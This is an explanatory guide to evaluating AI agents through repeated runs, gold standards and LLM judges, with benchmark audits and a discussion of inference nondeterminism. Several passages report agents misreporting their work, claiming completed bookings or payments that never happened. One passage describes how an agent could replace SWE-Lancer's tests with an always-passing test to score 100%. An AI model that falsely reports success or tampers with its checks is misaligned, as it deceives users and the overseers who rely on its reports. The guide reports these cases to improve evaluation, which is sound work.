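# Repeated-run evaluation of AI agents with LLM judges and gold standards

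## What repeated-run evaluation is and what it can show

Repeated-run evaluation tests an AI agent by running it several times on each of a fixed set of test cases, scoring every attempt, and looking for recurring errors. The scoring usually combines a comparison with a known correct result and a language model's assessment of what the agent did. Teams use the results to judge whether an agent is ready for customers, whether a change to it helped, and what to fix next.

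The practice is young. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Different teams can also use the same word to mean different things.

### Agents and the terms for testing them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads the situation, calls a tool such as a flight search, reads the result and picks its next step, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a limit. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), adds that the agent decides for itself how to do the task. The *agent scaffold* is the software that lets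 the model call tools and act over many steps. Testing an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Testing a single model reply takes a prompt, an answer and a check on the answer. An agent is harder to test because it acts over many steps, and an early mistake can affect every later step. It also changes its surroundings by writing to databases, sending emails or moving money. If the same agent gets the same request again, it may take different steps and reach a different result.

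An airline's support agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader who reads only that final message will pass the agent. Anthropic uses a case like this to distinguish the *transcript*, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, from the *outcome*, the state of the environment when the attempt ends.

An agent's report of what it did often differs from the actual result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined published results from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. In 45% of the 393 failures in the airline part, the agent closed by claiming a completed action although the final state was wrong. Advani classified the closing messages by their wording, and a hand check of 200 failures from all parts of the test agreed with the classification in 91.5% of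 cases. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe one such failure in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their agent clicked the "Pay" button on a travel site, skipped the page snapshot that would have shown the result, and announced a payment confirmation that appeared in no tool output. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and reported the booking as complete.

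A few more terms are necessary. A *task* is one fixed test case: an instruction, a starting environment and a criterion of success. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task; other texts call it a trial, sample, rollout or episode. One run of every task in the suite makes a *round*, and each round yields one overall score. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the agent, records the transcripts and applies the graders. (Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so the bare word "harness" can mean either thing.)

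A *grader* is the code, language model or person that scores a run. Code usually compares the run with a *gold standard*, the stored correct result, which may be an answer, a database state or a set of software tests. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score a run, usually against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria that a person could also apply.

### The example suite

All the worked calculations below use one invented evaluation, the *example suite*. Its numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence of anything.

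The agent in the example suite handles support requests for an airline. It attempts each of 40 tasks once per round for five rounds, which makes 200 runs. The gold standard for each task is the expected final state of the database. For a booking task, that might be one new reservation with the right passenger, flight and payment card, and no other changes. A run passes if the final database matches the gold standard. The LLM judge instead reads the transcript and assesses whether the agent handled the request properly and explained the result properly to the customer.

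The gold standard gives these counts:

| Passes in five runs | Tasks | Passed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 90 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 135 |

The *pass rate*, the share of runs that succeed, is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%.

### What repetition adds

A single round of the example suite would show, on average, 27 passes and 13 failures. Six of those failures would be tasks that the agent never solved in five attempts. The other seven or so would come from the 16 tasks that it solved only sometimes, and which of those tasks failed would change from round to round. One round can't show which failures belong to which group, but five rounds begin to separate consistent failures from occasional ones. An engineer can reproduce a failure that happens every time and trace its cause, whereas a task that fails once in five attempts may pass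 when the engineer tries it again.

The average alone cannot show this distinction. An agent that passed 27 tasks every time and failed the other 13 every time would also score 67.5%. So would an agent that passed 25 tasks in three of five runs and 15 tasks in four of five, although it would pass no task reliably. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, raises this problem and argues that a fixed set of failing tasks permits targeted repair, while failures that move from run to run do not. The second claim is somewhat too strong. An agent may occasionally forget the same identity check on any booking, so one error with one cause recurs across the suite even though no single task fails every time. Finding such patterns requires both repeating the runs and reading what the agent did in them.

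Real agents behave like the invented one. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, one agent went through 32 test points five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across those runs, so an agent's overall score can be stable even when its results on many individual tasks vary. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on the Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It solved 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

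Total scores also vary between identical rounds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of 500 software-repair tasks, with ten rounds for each agent and setting. The best and worst of ten identical rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A two-point gain between one round before a change and one round after it is therefore weak evidence that the change helped. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many agent configurations on four tasks. Among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46.1% from differences between configurations.

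Repeated runs can also differ in ways that a pass count doesn't show. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish outcome consistency (whether the agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time) from trajectory consistency (whether it takes similar actions in a similar order). An airline agent might book the right seat in all five runs but verify the customer's identity first in only three. Its outcomes would be consistent, but the two bookings made without first verifying identity would still be a compliance problem for the airline.

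*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each task as having a fixed but unknown success probability for a given agent and grader. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that probability. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success on a task will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the six tasks with no successes in the example suite are not proven to be impossible. Milletarì and Kundu also note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix. The 67.5% result therefore applies only to these 40 tasks until someone shows that they resemble what customers ask for. How precise the estimates are, and when to report pass@k (at least one success in *k* runs) or pass^k (success in all *k*), are statistical questions.

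### What the gold standard, the judge and the transcripts add

If a customer wants a particular flight and the airline's rules allow it, the correct reservation is known before the agent starts, and the agent's result can be checked against it. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, made this approach familiar in customer service with simulated airline and retail desks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each task so that the customer's wishes and the company's policy allowed only one final database, whatever course the conversation took. Code compared the database at the end with the stored one, and a further check tested whether the agent had told the customer any facts they needed, such as a refund amount.

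A comparison of this kind is inexpensive to run, repeatable, and unaffected by an agent's confident closing message. It can also be more accurate than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 120 tasks for agents that operate ordinary software. Code that read the application's state agreed with the human verdicts on 113 tasks. An LLM judge that used the agent's action record and screenshots agreed on 95, partly because near misses can look right on a screen. When code can read the result directly, there is little reason to use an LLM judge.

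But a run can leave the database correct and still be bad. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the same final state. The booking agent might put the right passenger on the right flight but never mention that the fare is non-refundable. No single correct wording of that explanation can be stored in advance, because many wordings are acceptable.

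*CXBench* (2026), a test for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, pairs a deterministic check with an LLM judge. The judge receives the recorded run and a checklist for the task, which covers such things as required disclosures and promises the agent must not make. It marks each item as a pass or a fail and gives evidence for the result, and a single failed item fails the judge's component of the test. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses scores from 1 to 5 on separate dimensions, so communication quality is scored separately from task completion. The prompt instructs the judge not to let a high score on one dimension inflate another.

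An LLM judge makes errors of its own, and the International Network advises evaluators to check its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. Even a sound judge will sometimes disagree with the gold standard, because the two measure different things.

The team learns little from either grader about why a run failed. A mismatch in the database shows that there is no reservation, but the team needs the transcript to see whether the agent chose the wrong flight, ignored an error from the payment tool, or never called the booking tool. These faults need different repairs. In the flight booking that Baek and colleagues describe, the useful finding is the skipped snapshot, which only a reader of the full record would notice. On a larger scale, the researchers at Princeton University had a language model check τ-bench transcripts against a list of constraints. Incorrect charges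 and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, which they could not have learned from the accuracy scores alone.

Transcripts sometimes show that an agent did well on a task it was scored as failing. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. A team that looked only at scores would have tried to fix an agent that had done well. Reading 200 transcripts takes a long afternoon. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends using AI tools to scan transcripts for measurement problems, though evaluators must also design and validate those tools.

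A team first writes the tasks and their gold standards, builds the harness and runs several rounds. It then calculates the success rates with error bars, writes the judge, checks the judge's verdicts against human verdicts, and interprets them alongside the gold-standard results. Next, it sorts the failed runs into named failure patterns and tests which patterns are real and how common they are. Finally, it changes the agent and runs the suite again to see whether the fix worked.

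## Choosing test cases and writing the gold standard

The checks that an agent's developers make by hand before each release can usually serve as the first test tasks. Anthropic recommends starting with these, then adding tasks from the bug tracker and support queue, beginning with the failures that hurt users most. For example, an airline customer's complaint that a refund went to the wrong card becomes a task with three parts: the customer's request, a copy of the account from that day, and the refund the airline should have made.

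Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks of this kind, a figure based on experience with product teams rather than an experiment. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can reveal. A mature agent improves in smaller steps, which only a larger and harder set will detect. There is good reason not to wait for hundreds of tasks, because product requirements translate directly into test cases early on, while a team that waits has to work out from a live system what success should mean.

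Complaints are often about things the agent should have done but didn't. A suite built only from these complaints will favour an agent that acts too readily, so it also needs cases where the action is wrong. When Anthropic tested web search in its chat product, the team added questions the model should answer from what it knows, such as who founded Apple, so that the tests would not favour a model that searches for almost everything. An airline suite should include both a customer who is owed a refund and one who asks just as firmly for a refund on a non-refundable fare.

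Tasks can also come from existing records, as they do in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software-repair tasks from public code repositories. People wrote these records for colleagues who could ask questions, so the description of a problem may not match the tests for its solution. Public records also end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of models from three companies reproducing the original fixes, or parts of them, from memory. Private support tickets largely avoid the training-data problem, but the recorded solution may still not match the task, because a ticket shows what an employee did for the customer, which may not be what the policy required.

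### Forms of gold standard

After choosing a task, evaluators have to write down what a correct result looks like. There are six common ways to do this, and many tasks need two of them together.

| Form | What it catches | Valid work it may reject | Cost of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or numeric answer | A wrong final value | The right value in another format or with other rounding | Low, once the format and tolerance are clear |
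| Unit tests | Code that doesn't do what it should, or breaks something else | A correct fix with different names or structure | Low if tests exist, high if engineers must vet them |
| Final database state | Missing, wrong or surplus changes, whatever the agent claims | A different but permissible end state | High at first: a simulated database, then every acceptable end state |
| List of required facts | Omissions in the agent's reply | A correct fact in unexpected words | Low for someone who knows the policy |
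| List of required actions | A skipped step that leaves no trace in the result | Another tool or route that serves the same purpose | Low, if the harness logs tool calls |
| Reference sequence of steps | Steps in the wrong order | Any other valid order | Low for one sequence, high for all valid ones |

Short answers are easy to write, but it is also easy to make them too strict. In CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research, a grader rejected "96.12" because the gold answer was "96.124991…". A numeric tolerance prevents this. Looser text matching can instead accept wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has separate checks for each way of grading. For a grader that searches for the right phrase anywhere in a reply, the checks include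 whether it can handle a "not" in front of the phrase and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer.

Unit tests run the agent's code and check its behaviour. Each task in SWE-bench Verified has some tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, and others that pass before the repair and must still pass after it (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The second group catches repairs that break something else. But programmers wrote these tests for one particular solution. OpenAI describes a task from the code checker pylint whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The instruction never mentions that name, so a working repair that gives the function a different name fails.

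Tests can also be too weak. KernelBench checks code for graphics processors by running it on random numbers, but Zhu and colleagues found that it never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Code that would have failed on other shapes passed, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Comparing final database states can catch errors that nobody predicted, if the comparison includes records the agent should have left alone. The usual fault is that the test author stored only one of several acceptable end states. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed every task in the airline and retail parts of τ-bench in *SABER* (2025). In one airline task, the customer could properly end up with either no checked bags or three free ones, but the gold standard accepted only the booking with none.

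Lists of required facts and actions cover what the database can't show. In an example from Anthropic, a refund task requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message. Such a list should contain only what the agent must do, and should leave out lookups because good runs differ in how many they make. Cuadron and colleagues compared runs with reference solutions and found that, for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Much of that gap arises because τ-bench defines success by the final database. Even so, a grader that counted lookups would have failed many runs that served the customer correctly.

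A reference sequence is the strictest of the six forms. One airline task asked for a change of flight, a change of passenger and three extra bags, and its annotation listed only one order for these steps. Cuadron and colleagues found three orders that complied with the policy and replaced the sequence with all three. Listing every valid order is manageable for three steps, but the number of valid orders can grow very quickly as tasks get longer.

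### Grading the result or the path

Anthropic advises against checking, in most cases, that the agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, although teams often want to. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee, and such a check counts those good runs as failures. This happens more often as agents improve. A check on the result lets the agent choose its own approach and needs fewer repairs when the team renames or adds a tool.

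The path still matters when, for example, a rule requires the agent to check identity or get explicit confirmation, because the final database does not record whether the agent did so.

The other situation arises when an agent could reach the right result without doing the work. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built on software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could write to. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace those tests with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs. An evaluator could detect this only from the record of what the agent did.

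It makes sense to pass or fail each run on its result and to add a path check only where a written rule requires one. In the example suite, a short script could search the tool calls to confirm that an identity check came before the first change to a booking. If the team reports that check separately, the 67.5% pass rate still measures only results, and the team can see how many of the 135 passing runs broke the rule.

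Anthropic also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at the first step.

### Checks before a task enters the suite

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, working independently, would give the same run the same verdict. Experts can do this fairly reliably when the material is clear. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) is an audit of a benchmark for agents that build data pipelines. Annotators looked at 50 columns of output from failed tasks and decided whether the agent or the benchmark caused each failure. Their agreement was 0.851, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It fell to 0.755 when they had to choose among 14 exact causes. The hardest causes to tell apart were unclear instructions and graders that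 were too strict about form. If two experts disagree about a task for either reason, the team should rewrite the task before running it.

Each task also needs a reference solution that passes the task's grader, which proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct result. The team should rerun the solution regularly, because tasks can break after they enter the suite. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found that twelve had stopped working properly because a software package, web service or web page had changed since release.

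A reference solution that passes can still be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which agents apply written policies, traced errors shared by the generation of a reference solution and its replay. If the test's author misreads the baggage rules and derives both the reference solution and the expected database from that reading, the two will match. Cuadron and colleagues found a similar error in τ-bench. The gold standard gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows one only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy would have failed. Someone other than the test's author should therefore check the reference solution against the policy.

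An agent that does nothing should fail, and this is worth testing. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed asked for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that changed nothing but copied the whole database into its reply would have passed 40%, because a few other tasks only required certain text to appear.

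The recommended cases where the action is wrong need a second criterion to pass this check, because the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. The agent must leave the booking alone and also tell the customer that the fare is non-refundable. If 10 of the 40 tasks in the example suite were refusals of this kind and lacked the second criterion, an agent that never replied would score 25%.

The last check is that the instruction states everything the grader looks for. The airline's policy counts as part of the instruction if the agent always has it. Anthropic reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at a particular path. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found a subtler mismatch in its own tasks, where the instruction told agents to reach a stated score but the grader required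 them to exceed it. Claude models lost marks for following the instruction and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

In customer service, the missing information is often a detail about the customer. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of τ-bench's 50 airline instructions and 53 of its 115 retail instructions to be underspecified. In a typical case, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the grader accepted only one of them.

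A drawback of strict admission is that it favours tidy tasks. Brand and Denain observe that the selection for SWE-bench Verified left a somewhat biased sample of programming work, in which the problem is clear and the solution unambiguous. Real customers are vague, and a suite can keep some of that vagueness if the simulated customer opens with an unclear request but supplies the missing detail when the agent asks. The two-card task then becomes a fair test of whether the agent asks which card to use.

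### What faulty gold standards have done to scores

Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found the rounding fault described above, ambiguous instructions, and tasks that no agent could reproduce exactly because their results varied by chance. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. A low score can therefore be a very poor measure of a model's ability, though we can't tell how much the grading faults alone lowered this one because both changes were made together.

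Audits of other benchmarks suggest that faults are common even in sets that experts have checked. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found faults among the tasks that leading agents couldn't solve. In 2026 OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task it audited, and found many more faults. OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

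Researchers outside software repair report similar rates. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, a cleaned version of τ-bench keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries.

| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks examined | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five leading agents all failed | 35% of those; 5–10% estimated for the full set |
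| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of those |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | All 731 by automatic filter, then 286 in depth | About 30% of the full set |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | All 89 | 31% |
| τ-bench, airline | Princeton | All 50 | 48% |
| BIRD | *SALUS* | 200 at random from 1,534 | 34% |

The highest figure, 59.4%, applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty. Even if every task that OpenAI left out is sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, are faulty. That is well above Brand and Denain's estimate, although they say they judged strictly to find an upper bound. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The BIRD figure is easier to generalise because the sample was random. BIRD's maintainers later revised their tasks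 by hand but left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks in the sample unchanged.

Faults also change comparisons between agents. When Cuadron and colleagues repaired the original airline tasks in τ-bench, GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%, which moved GPT-5 from last place to first. Princeton dropped the faulty tasks instead, and the best accuracy in its results is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the remaining 26. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, has since adopted many outside corrections in a new version, τ³-bench.

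The damage to rankings is not always so severe. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after repair, scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the movement among the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50% once the grader stopped rejecting valid solutions. Some repairs made tasks harder to pass, and the two weakest agents' scores fell.

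High scores can also be a sign of faulty tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, but only about 70% of its tasks are sound, so at least a tenth of the tasks must be both faulty and passed. Some of these have tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix, which OpenAI's human reviewers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the set. Others may have hidden requirements that a model knew from its training data. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 doing this on the older benchmark, where the instruction never asked for a particular parameter but the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

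A private suite that one team wrote in a few weeks is unlikely to have a lower fault rate than these. At a fault rate of 30%, the example suite would contain 12 faulty tasks. The six tasks that the agent never passed are the first to examine, since Anthropic finds that a task with no passes in many attempts is usually broken. Such tasks also distort failure counts.

Language models can help find faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues had agents read each task's instruction, tests and past transcripts and propose faults for a person to confirm. The agents flagged 14 of 34 tasks from another collection, and human reviewers agreed with 12 of those flags. The agents missed a wrong reference answer and a grader whose verdict changed from run to run, so a person still has to check the tasks the agents don't flag.

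### Incomplete references

A gold standard can leave out correct answers even when every answer it lists is correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines questions with open-ended answers, where the grader compares each reply with a stored list of acceptable ones. People labeled 624 answers for factual correctness. An LLM judge using the stored list accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. Most of these rejections occurred where the list was incomplete.

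Exact text matching was stricter. In a set of 141 answers, it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues instead accepted any reply that contained a listed answer, they rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

A match with the gold standard is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. A wrong answer can match only if it happens to coincide with one of the few answers on the list, whereas a correct answer fails to match whenever the list's author didn't think of it or worded it differently. Feng and colleagues estimated that in a larger public collection, about 4% of the answers marked correct were wrong, while about 30% of those marked incorrect were right.

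They built a grader on this principle. It accepts a match and otherwise checks evidence it retrieved without seeing the answer. On new data, it scored correct answers an average of 0.08 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, while LLM judges that saw only the stored list scored them 0.16 to 0.20 too low. It gave wrong answers slightly higher scores than those judges did.

The principle holds only if a match is hard to get by accident and the reference is correct. The do-nothing agent showed that an unchanged database is easy to match, and unit tests that cover little are also easy to pass. Matching the mistaken $150 certificate would be evidence of an error.

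When the references are sound, a team with limited time should first read the runs that don't match them. In the example suite, these are the 65 failed runs. The team should then read a smaller sample of the 135 runs that passed. If a failed run reached a valid end state missing from the gold standard, the team adds that state and regrades all five runs of the task.

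## Building the harness and understanding why identical runs differ

A team can regrade an old run only if the evaluation harness kept a full record of it, and runs of a task count as repeats only if they all started from the same state. Even when a harness meets both requirements, the same agent will sometimes succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next.

### One run, step by step

The harness takes each of the 200 runs in the example suite through the same steps:

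1. Create a fresh copy of the airline's database from a stored snapshot, and set the simulated clock to the date in the task.
2. Start the agent with fixed versions of the model, the system prompt (its standing instructions), the tools and the scaffold. Start the simulated customer with fixed versions too.
3. Record every message, tool call and tool result until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.
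4. Copy the final database before anything else can change it.
5. Run the graders on that copy and on the transcript.
6. Store the record and delete the environment.

Anthropic adds that the agent under test should work roughly the same way as the one in production. A simplified scaffold may be easier to test, but its results describe a different agent from the one customers use.

The environment needs testing before any agent runs in it. Buchanan and colleagues describe repairs that the company Z.ai made to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a missing package of system utilities had been crashing one agent. Environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A broken environment can also raise scores. On one Terminal-Bench task, a faulty build left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. After the repair, the pass rate fell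 from 53.3% to 36.7%. A reference solution may well pass in such an environment, so the team should also confirm that a wrong solution fails.

Fixed versions matter because changes to the harness also affect scores. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and models scored significantly higher. It gave the upgraded test a new version number, reran the key models, and now shows only results from that version onwards by default. A team that changes its own harness also needs a new baseline. Teams that use a hosted model can request an exact version, but the provider may still change the systems behind it, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary.

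### What a run record must hold

Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run an agent and grade its work separately. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to grade a saved log later, or with a different grader, without running the agent again. This saves a lot of time and money while a team is still revising its judge, but it works only if the log holds everything a future grader might need.

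| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Identity | Task and its version, round number, start and end times |
| Agent | Exact model version, sampling settings, system prompt, tool definitions, scaffold version |
| Environment | Starting snapshot, software versions, limits on time, memory and tokens |
| Transcript | The full input to each model call, each reply, each tool call and its raw result, the simulated customer's messages |
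| Outcome | The complete final database and any files the agent made |
| Ending | Whether the agent finished, hit a limit or met an error; earlier attempts and why they failed |
| Grades | Each grader's version, verdict and evidence |

Two of these entries are easy to record incompletely. The first is the full input to the model, which may contain retrieved documents, memory and policy text as well as the conversation. Teams often log only the conversation. If the other material differed between two runs, the model received different inputs, and only a log of the full input will show the difference. The second is the final database. If the harness stores only "does not match" instead of the database itself, the team can't regrade the run after adding a second acceptable end state.

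*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) also stores a hash of each source file in its test procedure. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so a team can check later whether two rounds used the same code.

### Sampling and temperature

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. If token *i* has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

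pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Hydari and Iqbal work through an invented support agent with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token:

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
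| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would start all five runs by looking up the order only about one time in ten (0.637⁵ ≈ 0.10). A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different runs

Repeated runs usually differ even when the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

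A model server groups requests from many users into batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the size of these batches, which rises and falls with traffic. A different batch size can change the order in which the server adds the same numbers, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied, the top one can change.

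The lab sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab changed the server's calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical.

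The fix slows inference. In the lab's timing test, it increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, another serving program, which can also repeat random draws from a stored seed. Higher numerical precision also reduces differences between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model on mathematics problems under different serving configurations. Over 90% of the problems produced diverging texts with the common 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Teams that run their own model server can use these remedies, but most teams rent a model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the problem as present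 in production systems.

Exact repetition is useful for debugging because an engineer can replay a failure and change one thing at a time. But it is a poor way to estimate a success rate, since five identical runs give no more information than one, and customers will encounter the variation that the test has removed.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of this variation, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified across twelve setups. They tested three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. The table shows the mean score over ten rounds and the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical round falls from the mean.

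| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

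Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. Devstral-2 at temperature 0 had the largest gap between the best and worst of ten rounds, 6.0 points (60.6% to 66.6%). Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the apparent increase at temperature 0 may be chance, but the expected drop to zero clearly didn't happen.

Setting the temperature to 0 also made one agent, DeepSWE-preview, score 11 points lower in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other. A team that tests at temperature 0 for stability but deploys at another setting may be measuring a considerably worse agent than the one its customers get.

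Bjarnason and colleagues then compared pairs of transcripts to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median rose from token 9 to token 32. Even at temperature 0, the transcripts typically diverged within their first 1%.

An early difference matters because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. In an agent, a different phrase can also lead to a different tool call, which returns different information for the agent to use in choosing its next step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent that writes either `lookup_order` or `escalate_case`. The two differ by a few tokens, but the first retrieves the customer's order and the second passes the case to a person.

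For example, Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on a task that required changing how a component of the web framework Django steps through pages. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

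Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the early difference, which is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it. The mistake that made the first run fail came later, after it had found the right file, and another attempt might have avoided it. An engineer could test the explanation by restarting several runs from token 94 with each wording and comparing the success rates.

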